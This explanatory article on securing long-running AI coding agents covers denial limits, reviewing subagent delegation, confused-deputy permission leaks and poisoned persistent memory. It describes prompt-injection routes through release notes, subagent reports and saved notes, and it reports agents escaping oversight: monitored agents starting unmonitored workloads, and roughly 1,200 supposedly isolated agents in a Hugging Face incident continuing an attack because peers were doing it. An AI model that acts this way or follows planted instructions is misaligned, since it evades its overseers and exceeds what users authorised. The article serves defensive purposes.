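Ending the run is the safer choice, and it does little harm to the nightly update, because the user finds an explanation in the morning and OpenAI's service can resume a session where it left off. The limit of 20 denials is a problem in very long runs, because at auto mode's false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent that does nothing wrong would reach it after about 5,000 tool calls. Codex's limit of 10 denials in the last 50 reviews avoids this, because old false alarms drop out of the count.

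Some actions are better left until someone is available to approve them. Engineers at Nuro and at the healthcare company Garner Health told Anthropic that they don't let Claude communicate with other people on its own. An engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when he works on production infrastructure. An agent running overnight can still draft messages and prepare infrastructure changes for approval in the morning.

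### Handing work to other agents

A long task often involves subagents. In the nightly update, the main agent might have one subagent read the release notes and another repair the tests. The main agent writes each subagent's instructions, and the subagent receives them where a user's message would normally be.

Delegation can make an unauthorised action look authorised. Suppose the main agent decides that old branches are in the way and tells a subagent to delete them, though the user never mentioned branches. A reviewer that checks only the subagent's conversation will find a clear instruction to delete them that appears to come from the user.

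Auto mode therefore reviews each task when the main agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare the assignment with the user's own words and refuse it. The subagent's actions then go through the usual checks. When the subagent finishes, the reviewer reads its whole action history, because a planted instruction may have misled the subagent partway through. If the reviewer finds a problem, it adds a warning to the results instead of discarding them. This preserves useful work, but the warning comes too late to prevent anything the subagent has already done, and the main agent may not give it enough weight. Anthropic publishes no separate error rates for the reviews at delegation and completion.

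Subagents can also make an agent safer. A subagent can read the release notes and return only a few facts, such as which functions have new names, so the main agent never reads the attacker's text. Anthropic warns that the main agent may trust this report more than the raw notes because it came from its own subagent. If the report repeats a planted instruction as a recommended step, that instruction then carries more authority than it did in the notes. Restricting the report to a fixed format with no free text reduces this risk. Giving the subagent its own sandbox and no credentials also helps, since even a badly misled subagent can then do little except return wrong facts.

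Agents can also pass tasks to existing agents that have their own credentials. Help Net Security notes that the first agent then gets results produced with the second agent's permissions, which nobody gave to the first. This is another case of the confused deputy, since an agent that can't read the customer database may be able to get its contents through one that can. The services the second agent uses need to check who made the original request and what that person allowed. A task token like the one OpenAI recommends would help with this.

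Monitoring also has to cover the workloads that agents start. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI found cases of monitored agents starting unmonitored workloads. OpenAI is working towards a system that automatically stops any workload without an approved monitoring plan, but has given no timetable.

Agents may influence each other even when none of them is in charge. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but added, "peers doing it. We should continue" (Help Net Security quotes the passage from METR's investigation). This is a good reason to block communication between agents that don't need it, although one remark isn't enough to establish how much the other agents' behaviour mattered.

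### Stored memory

A planted instruction normally disappears from the prompt when the session ends. But a persistent agent saves notes for later, and it may save the instruction with them and read it again each time it starts. Anthropic says this can happen in the product's memory feature, CLAUDE.md files, shared workspaces, and the folders where scheduled agents keep their state.

Suppose the release notes contain a false claim that the project now requires packages from a different server. On Monday the agent saves this as a useful fact. On Tuesday it finds the claim in its own notes, with nothing to show that a stranger wrote it. Deleting the release notes no longer helps, and neither does replacing the sandbox if the new one loads the same saved state. The agent can also act on the claim much later. OpenClaw, for example, can remember interactions from weeks or months ago, according to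 Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*.

One defence is to control which files can give the agent standing instructions. *Codex CLI's Persistent Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Codex, as of version 0.150.0, ignores a project's AGENTS.md, its file of instructions for agents, unless the user trusts the project. An untrusted repository can no longer use that file to add tasks to a persistent agent's work. The change doesn't cover later edits to a trusted project's file, or notes that the agent writes itself. NVIDIA's rule against letting agents edit such files would cover some of these cases.

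Anthropic expects that harnesses will increasingly need classifiers that check saved content at the start of a session. Checking this content is harder than scanning a web page, because a project's notes are supposed to contain instructions, and a false note about a package server looks much like a true one.

Keeping memories separate limits how far a bad note can spread. When OpenClaw runs on Codex, each agent has its own settings and saved state, isolated from the user's personal Codex setup. For the nightly update, the user could also store the agent's notes in git and record the source of each one. The notes would then appear alongside the code in the morning's review, and the user could delete any that came from a stranger's release notes before the next run.
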